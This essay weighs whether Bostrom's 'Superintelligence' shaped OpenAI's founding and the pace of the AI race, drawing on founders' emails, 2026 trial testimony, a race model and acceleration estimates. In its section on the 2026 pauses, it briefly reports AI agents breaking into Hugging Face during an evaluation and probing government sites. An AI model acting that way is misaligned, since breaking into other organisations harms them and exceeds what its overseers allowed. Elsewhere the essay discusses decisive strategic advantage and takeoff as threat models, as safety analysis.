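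Sutskever was a leading researcher in deep learning. In 2012 he, another student and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, published a paper that surprised the field. The three then took bids from companies that wanted to hire them, and Google won with an offer of $44 million. In 2015 OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after that.

Sutskever's emails first clearly discuss Bostrom's subject on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Hassabis had emailed Musk that sharing AI openly could be dangerous, with a link to a blog post explaining why. In Sutskever's summary for his colleagues, the post argued that if AI suddenly became much more powerful, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe one. He called the sudden jump a "hard takeoff", an older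 term for what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff. Sutskever clearly understood the argument, but he was discussing it because of a rival's email and a blog post, and he had already joined OpenAI.

In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but pointed out that Musk was asking for enough control to create one himself. Their fear resembles Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but they may have got it from Musk, with whom they had worked for almost two years. He had been complaining about DeepMind in similar terms since before OpenAI launched. In November 2015 he suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". That phrase comes from Tolkien, and Musk, who had lost his stake in DeepMind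 to a friend he distrusted, could have formed this fear without Bostrom's influence.

Nothing in these emails suggests that the book recruited either Brockman or Sutskever.

### A chain that bypasses the book

Keach Hagey, a journalist who published a biography of Altman in 2025, traces OpenAI back to Yudkowsky. In her account, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Thiel's later conversations with Altman about AI helped inspire OpenAI. Thiel and Altman were close enough that Altman modeled the job he offered Musk on Thiel's part-time role at Y Combinator. Thiel was also among those who pledged money when OpenAI launched.

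Altman has given this version some support. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing, since he knew that Yudkowsky regarded the company as a disaster. Still, he chose to include the claim about OpenAI, which is stronger than anything he wrote about Bostrom.

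Hassabis also met Musk through Thiel's firm. If Yudkowsky had not made the introduction to Thiel, Thiel might never have invested in DeepMind, and Hassabis might not have been at the conference where he met Musk. All of this happened by 2012. The last link is the least certain because it depends on private conversations between Thiel and Altman that people described years later.

Hagey's account leaves open the possibility that the book influenced Altman. Thiel may have persuaded him that AGI was worth building, and Bostrom may have convinced him that it was dangerous. But Thiel would still have influenced Altman if Bostrom had never published. Yudkowsky's absence would have made a much bigger difference, since Bostrom had also drawn on his ideas.

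### What the founders told the jury

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business with Microsoft's help. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. The legal question was whether the founders had broken promises about money and control, but lawyers on both sides also asked why the founders had started the laboratory.

| Witness | Motive the witness gave | Reason for caution |
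|---|---|---|
| Musk | Page didn't care whether people survived, and Google had no counterweight | His case depended on having founded a charity for the public good |
| Altman | No single person should control AGI | He was explaining why he had resisted Musk's demands |
| Brockman | The mission of benefiting humanity as a whole | His stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion |

Musk's account is the fullest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he said Google had all the money, computers and talent. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors that Musk really cared about beating Google. The two sides therefore agreed that Google was the rival, but disagreed about whether Musk wanted to restrain it for humanity's sake or his own. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that Altman's explanation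 was mainly about the later fight for control, when the other founders refused to let Musk run a proposed for-profit company.

One of Musk's lawyers counted more than fifty times that Brockman mentioned the mission in two days. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) also reports that Brockman wrote in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A person can want both to serve the mission and to get rich, and the entry dates from two years after the founding. The entry is still a good reason not to rely on what founders say about their motives once their shares have made them rich.

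None of these three credited Bostrom's book in the testimony that reporters described, and neither Musk nor Altman mentions it in the emails in which they planned the laboratory. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI from its early days and later joined its board, testified about a different book, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She said that she first read it at 13, that she had read it 10 to 15 times in all, and that it influenced what she wanted to do in life. Kurzweil is much more optimistic than Bostrom, so hope could lead a reader to OpenAI as easily as fear could.

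The silence about *Superintelligence* is only weak evidence against its influence, because people arranging salaries and board seats don't usually discuss their reading. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also told the lawyers that the trial was not about the dangers of AI, and she barred discussion of existential threats. Even so, Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side was paying $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, presented something like Bostrom's idea when he told the court that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead.

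There are also reasons to distrust the founders' memories. They were describing conversations from eleven years earlier, after years of public feuding, in a case where Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit. The judge remarked that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). In March 2023 Musk posted that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, but the figure at the trial was about $38 million. Since he was that far off about his own donations, he could also have misremembered which conversation made him start a laboratory.

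The verdict didn't settle whose memory was better, because the nine jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. They reached this advisory finding on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours, and the judge accepted it that day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

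The emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony, because nobody writing them knew that OpenAI would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But they aren't neutral either, since Altman was trying to win Musk over and would naturally have stressed what Musk cared about.

### Which founder would be missing

Even if Bostrom had never published the book, Musk would still have had the conversation with Hassabis, the lost investment and at least some of the arguments with Page. He had more reasons than he needed to want a rival to Google. Brockman and Sutskever joined a project that Altman and Musk were already planning, and there is no sign that they needed the book to do so.

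Altman was interested in AI before July 2014, but he publicly expressed fear of it only after the book came out, and he recommended the book in the post where he first did so. He could have picked up the same fear from Musk's speeches, from the article by Hawking and Russell, or from Thiel and others he knew. He might also have proposed the laboratory without that fear, simply because he thought AGI was coming and didn't want Google to own it. The book was probably not essential to him, but it is easier to imagine it changing what he did than what Musk did.

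Because OpenAI needed both men, the book had to be essential to only one of them for the laboratory to depend on it. If *a* is the chance that Altman wouldn't have acted without the book, and *m* is the same chance for Musk, then the chance that OpenAI depended on it is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*),

assuming that the two are independent. Guessing 20% for Altman and 5% for Musk gives 24%. More sceptical guesses of 10% and 2% give 12%, and generous ones of 40% and 10% give 46%. Nobody can measure these chances, and someone who thinks Altman was bluffing in 2015 would put his lower. But it takes quite generous assumptions to make the book more likely than not to have been necessary. Even if it was, the effect might have been a delay, since Altman could have had the same idea a year or two later, for instance after AlphaGo's victory.

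### Which dollar

OpenAI's founders promised much more money than they raised. In November 2015, Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk told him that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should say $1 billion. He offered to cover whatever other people didn't provide. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

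Musk's share was larger in the first years, when money mattered most. His staff recorded gifts of $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017, while OpenAI's tax returns for those years show total revenue of about $46 million. He therefore gave about two-thirds of the early money, though this is a rough estimate because some of his gifts went through another nonprofit. According to The Verge, Musk had agreed in early 2016 to give more, $20 million a year for three years, alongside $10 million a year from Altman. Without Musk, the laboratory would have been smaller or would have needed investors sooner. But he was the founder least likely to have needed the book to persuade him, so most of the early money probably didn't depend on it.

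The money with the best-documented link to the book came later, from Open Philanthropy, which granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. This grant is presumably part of the $90 million from other donors, in which case it accounts for up to a third of that sum. Karnofsky has explained how the book's reception changed his mind about AI risk. If the book brought his programme forward by a year, then without the book OpenAI might have received the grant in 2018, just as Musk was leaving the board and the other founders were looking for new money. The grant might have been more useful to them then.

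### Which parts of the mission

Even without the book, OpenAI could have been founded and still have differed from other AI companies. In 2015 it stood out because it was a nonprofit, promised to put safety first, and planned to share its work.

Altman suggested a nonprofit in his first email, as a way to make the technology belong to the world. This fits Bostrom's common good principle, and Altman may have had that in mind. But he and Musk also wanted to hire people away from Google, and they couldn't match its salaries. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In court, Musk explained the choice by saying that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. But in November 2015 he had thought a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

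The book probably had the most influence on OpenAI's plans for safety. In October 2015, Altman suggested that he and Musk start a "Safety Board", which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later, he wanted the bylaws to require the board's approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These plans suggest that he took the threat in his February post seriously. But they also resemble the oversight that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google, so Altman could have copied the idea from his main rival. Safety was also less prominent in public. In their drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs, Musk and Altman wrote about benefiting humanity and not concentrating power in a few hands, but neither mentioned extinction or safety.

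OpenAI's commitment to openness owed little to Bostrom. The founders feared that one company would control AGI, so they planned to spread the technology as widely as possible. Altman called this the "distributed version of the future" and thought it seemed the safest. Bostrom also worried about a single dominant project, but he recommended that rivals collaborate, and he later wrote about the risks of publishing AI research openly. If his book influenced the plan for openness, Altman and Musk accepted his description of the problem but came up with their own solution.

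The book is thus more likely to have influenced OpenAI's mission than its existence. That mission helped OpenAI to compete, even if a laboratory worried about safety seems better than one that isn't. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. He proposed raising their pay, then told Musk that the recruits were in high spirits and welcomed the offers, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Some of those researchers might have turned down an ordinary start-up. If the book made OpenAI's purpose more convincing to them, it also helped OpenAI hire the people who made its systems more powerful.

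## Whether the book made the race to build AI faster

Even if the book helped to create OpenAI, it may not have made AGI arrive any sooner. Google already owned DeepMind and had more money, computers and researchers than its rivals, so a new laboratory could have changed who was ahead without changing when AGI would be built. A new competitor can also make a race closer without making it faster. If one company builds AGI in 2035 and its nearest rival would need until 2040, the leader has time to stop and check its work. If the rival would also get there in 2035, the leader loses that time, even though AGI arrives in the same year. Bostrom worried mainly about how close the race would be, while his critics often talk about how fast it is.

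The book could also have affected the race without OpenAI, by persuading people elsewhere that coming first was worth a great deal.

### What Bostrom wrote about coming first

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long a system takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it (the takeoff) and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. In past technological races, the lead was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the takeoff lasts a week, a rival six months behind has no chance to catch up, and the leader may be able to stop anyone else from ever doing so. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, rivals can copy the leader's ideas and hire away its staff.

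Bostrom wanted rival projects to collaborate because the prize for building superintelligence first would tempt them to skip precautions. If they worked together, they could take more time, spend more on safety, and share ideas about the control problem. To spread the benefits, he suggested that companies promise in advance to give away any profits above a very high ceiling. Such a promise costs a company almost nothing when hardly anyone expects profits to reach the ceiling.

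A reader could find Bostrom's account of what the winner would gain much more convincing than his advice. He explains in detail how one project might come to dominate the world but, as Brundage complained, doesn't explain how competitors could come to cooperate. They may not cooperate even if they invest in one another, since Google later bought a stake in Anthropic and the two companies went on competing.

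### A model of the race

Nine months before the book came out, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Bostrom included a version of the model in the book.

In the model, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each precaution a team takes reduces its chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

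Unlike a single cautious developer, the teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any of the teams is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss. That happens at

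*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ* ÷ (*en*),

provided that *μ* is less than *en*. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. With *μ* set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

| Number of teams | Risk if enmity is 1 | Risk if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities. If two hostile teams know exactly how capable they both are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

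Nobody can measure enmity or *μ*, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI matters, and it doesn't include timing, so it can't show whether a race brings AGI forward. But it shows why the number of existing competitors matters when judging OpenAI. At full enmity, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, while a fifth raises it only from 75% to 80%. Founding OpenAI was therefore very dangerous if DeepMind would otherwise have been alone at the front, but it mattered much less if several companies were about to join the race anyway.

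### Whether the founders ignored the advice

The OpenAI founders' emails about Google and an "AGI dictatorship" show that they believed winning the race could bring enormous power, whether or not they got the idea from Bostrom. They followed about half of his advice, since they wanted to share the benefits of AI but not to collaborate with DeepMind. In the model's terms, they added a team to the race and chose its purpose partly because they distrusted the leading team.

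Some of Bostrom's advice about collaboration reappeared in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good aims came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. But OpenAI could decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and in 2026 it was still competing with both Google and Anthropic. The founders had therefore noticed Bostrom's plea, but it affected what they did much less than the fear that a rival would get there first.

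### The dispute over openness

OpenAI's plan to share its work soon drew criticism from one of Bostrom's admirers. When the lab launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that everything it developed would be available to everyone, even an AI that surpassed human intelligence. Levy asked whether that would help a Dr Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one.

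The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was the wrong threat to worry about. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't worry about control. Dr Amoral has the easier job, so the hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give him a lead. But if Dr Good publishes his work, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr Good is still testing, which means openness lets the least careful developer anywhere set the pace.

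Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he thought governments could in that case deal with a company that became too powerful, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. In a fast takeoff, hardly any time would pass between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled, so giving everyone a copy wouldn't help. He compared OpenAI to people who are so afraid of one country having nuclear weapons that they send every household instructions for an unstable bomb.

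Alexander recommended *Superintelligence* in the essay and said that several people involved in OpenAI had read Bostrom. He also reported, from conversations with people in the field, that various teams were already rushing forward faster than anyone had expected. He suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation. This evidence is second-hand, and he didn't name the teams, but it suggests that some insiders thought the race had begun before OpenAI could have caused it.

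This was the post that Hassabis sent to Musk. In the email summarising it for his colleagues, Sutskever also wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the technology, not that everyone should see the science. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI later held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months in 2019, and in 2023 it published very little about how it had built GPT-4.

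Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), was less sure than Alexander that openness was a mistake. He expected it to have only a modest effect on how soon superintelligence arrived. He thought the bigger danger was that companies with the same algorithms would differ only in their computers and data, so more of them would be close to the lead. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a company can do that work and still be first with a year's lead, but not with a month's. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one.

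Bostrom thought one advantage of openness was that it made a small group less likely to seize the future. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman hoped, pointing out that competition between modern humans had done little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. He favoured openness about safety methods and a laboratory's goals, which seemed useful whether or not it was useful to share the code.

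Alexander used Bostrom's argument against OpenAI's plan. If that helped make OpenAI more secretive, the book slightly slowed the race it may have helped start. But OpenAI would probably have stopped sharing its best work anyway, because a company with a valuable product has a commercial reason to keep secrets.

### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed

OpenAI sped up AI mainly by spending heavily to make a known method bigger. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. The next year, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used it to build GPT-1, which learned by predicting text. GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a thousand times larger and could attempt many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Other companies could then see that larger models were worth the money.

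ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* says that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, while Google and Chinese technology companies hurried to release chatbots. Google declared a "code red" because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought ChatGPT might threaten its search business, which was its main source of income. That threat was reason enough to hurry, so the book's idea of a decisive strategic advantage probably had little to do with Google's response.

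In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao argues that OpenAI set the rules for the industry and that nothing about this form of AI was inevitable. She notes that GPT-4 was reportedly more than 15,000 times larger than GPT-1, released five years earlier. Google merged its AI laboratories after OpenAI got ahead of it. Baidu made staff who were using AI to look for new drugs suspend their research and give up their computer chips so that it could build a chatbot. This shows how the race could speed up language models by slowing down other kinds of AI. It is weaker evidence that AI as a whole advanced faster, though the enormous new investment suggests it did.

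There is a good case that much of this would have happened anyway. Google had the transformer, the computers and several unreleased chatbots, including Meena, which it described in 2020, and LaMDA, which it described in 2021. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes Pichai as saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line".

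Pichai has an interest in making OpenAI's lead sound short. He admitted that Google's chatbot had many problems in 2022. When Google released its first Gemini model a year later, under intense pressure, it had to apologise for some of the results. Without that pressure, Google might have waited much longer than a few months. PaLM isn't independent evidence either, because by then Google had seen what GPT-3 could do.

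Falling costs also limit how far one ambitious laboratory can bring progress forward. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every *h* years, and OpenAI is willing to pay *k* times as much as the next company, that company can afford the same model

*h* × log<sub>2</sub>*k*

years later. If costs halve every year and OpenAI will pay four times as much, its lead is two years. These figures are invented, and the lead would be shorter if the other company also raised its budget. But they show that OpenAI could have mattered a good deal in 2020, when few companies would spend so much on a language model, and less once Google decided to match it. By December 2025 Google had caught up so well that Altman declared a "code red" of his own.

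Many of OpenAI's researchers would have worked on AI even if OpenAI hadn't existed. Sutskever left Google to join, and he might have done similar work with more computers if he had stayed. OpenAI's contribution was therefore the difference between what its staff achieved and what they would have achieved elsewhere.

### Anthropic

OpenAI also influenced the race through Anthropic, a rival that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to start in 2021. They thought a company building the most powerful models needed to take safety more seriously. Jaan Tallinn, who had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing, led Anthropic's first large round of investment. Anthropic therefore has roots in the movement that Bostrom's book helped enlarge, but it owes at least as much to Yudkowsky and to what its founders learned at OpenAI.

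At first Anthropic tried not to speed up the race to build AI. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Holding Claude back may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, but it couldn't stop a competitor from starting one.

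How much Anthropic then sped up AI is disputed. In a 2023 online discussion, a critic guessed that its existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly because he thought fear of Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that launching a product three months early doesn't make every later discovery arrive three months early. He argued that research would have continued anyway, and that GPT-4 would have impressed investors whether or not ChatGPT had come first. His distinction is sound, though he had a financial interest in both companies, which he disclosed. He also said he had worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, before the chatbot boom.

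### Estimates in days, weeks and months

The most detailed published argument about acceleration concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop. People judge a model's answers, and engineers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted to test a basic way of making AI do what people want, so that researchers could find its flaws and work on better methods. It also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and therefore commercially valuable.

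Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that he had been among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not the top ten. His "wild guess" was that his work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He believed that human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more powerful. No other laboratory except Anthropic had set up a similar system, and he didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. So he doubted that anyone else would have done it at about the same time.

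Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that training on good examples of conversation would have worked nearly as well as human feedback. He also objected to crediting one product with so much investment when OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest had also contributed.

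The two disagreed less about the money than they had thought. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so his $10 billion was 2–5% of the total. In their later exchange, Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks, though neither of them proposed that range.

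Evidence from the next few weeks favoured Habryka. ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and he raised his estimate of its impact by half. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, then behaved so badly that he thought it wasn't a viable product. He believed, based on another researcher's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, training with human feedback mattered more than Christiano had claimed, but that wouldn't show how long other companies would have taken to adopt it.

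| Who made the estimate | What would have been missing | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days in powerful AI |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks in AGI |
| An online critic | Anthropic | Three to five months in powerful AI |
| Pichai | OpenAI's lead over Google in chatbots | A few months in a Google chatbot |

None of these is an estimate for OpenAI as a whole. That estimate would have to include GPT-3 and the investment that followed it. A speedup of a year seems a reasonable guess. Google could have built something like GPT-3 without OpenAI, but it had shown little hurry to do so. Several years seems too long, because the transformer was public, computing was getting cheaper and Google had plenty of money.

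The book's expected effect is smaller than OpenAI's, because OpenAI might have existed without it. If there was a 24% chance that the laboratory depended on the book, and OpenAI brought AGI forward by a year, then the book brought it forward by about three months on average. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by only a month, the book's average effect is about a week, and if by three years, about nine months. The book probably made no difference by this route, but if OpenAI did depend on it, the book had the same effect as OpenAI. The averages would be lower if the founders would otherwise have started a similar laboratory a year or two later.

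### Safety work and the 2026 pauses

A laboratory founded by people worried about AI might offset some of this by being more careful than its competitors. OpenAI employed safety researchers from the start, and Anthropic made safety its purpose. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon had all published policies on the worst risks from their models, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Many such policies cover the danger that AI might improve itself without people, which is how Bostrom's intelligence explosion begins.

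In 2026 the companies went further and stopped some of their work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved a release planned for October.

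These pauses show that companies can stop even in a close race. But they stopped after alarming incidents, which might have frightened executives who had never heard of Bostrom. The companies also doubt that they can keep pausing alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that industry leaders want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are. That February, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Bostrom had described this problem in his paper on openness.

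Many of the people calling for restraint worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose founding intensified the race. That July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the ability to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. An unofficial copy of an earlier list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories. About three-quarters of them worked at Anthropic (533) or OpenAI (330), and 191 worked at Google.

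The book helped to spread the worry that many of the signatories shared, but whether it deserves credit for this caution depends on how laboratories would have behaved without it. If OpenAI had never started, DeepMind would probably have led the field, and its founders had insisted on independent oversight of AGI before the book came out. They might have had enough of a lead to pause without asking anyone else to. But Google might have overruled them, and there would have been fewer worried employees elsewhere to object. The safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore makes up for some of the harm of a closer race, but the pauses don't show that it makes up for all of it.

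### If faster progress is a good thing

Some people who worry about extinction still think it was better for language models to arrive early. Christiano argues that most useful safety research will happen when people can study systems close to the dangerous ones. If companies had held back, computers would have kept getting cheaper, and someone could later have made a sudden jump by spending a lot at once. An early start would therefore make progress more gradual and give people more time to study each stage. Christiano thought these benefits cancelled most of the value of delay, though not necessarily all of it. But the race also led chip makers to expand, which created some of the computing power that makes later jumps possible.

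For people who care mainly about everyone alive today, speed has a more direct value. Bostrom points out that nearly 1% of the population dies each year, so even a small change in the date of superintelligence could matter greatly if it prevented most of those deaths. About 60 million people now die each year, or five million a month. If superintelligence would save them all, bringing it forward by a month would save five million lives. With eight billion people alive, that would balance an increase in the risk of extinction of

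5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

If the book brought superintelligence forward by three months, the corresponding figure is about 0.19 points. By this standard, the book did good as long as it raised the risk by less than that. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, which is very optimistic, and it ignores everyone who might be born later. Someone who counts future generations equally would see very little benefit in gaining three months and would regard even 0.19 points of extra risk as a disaster.
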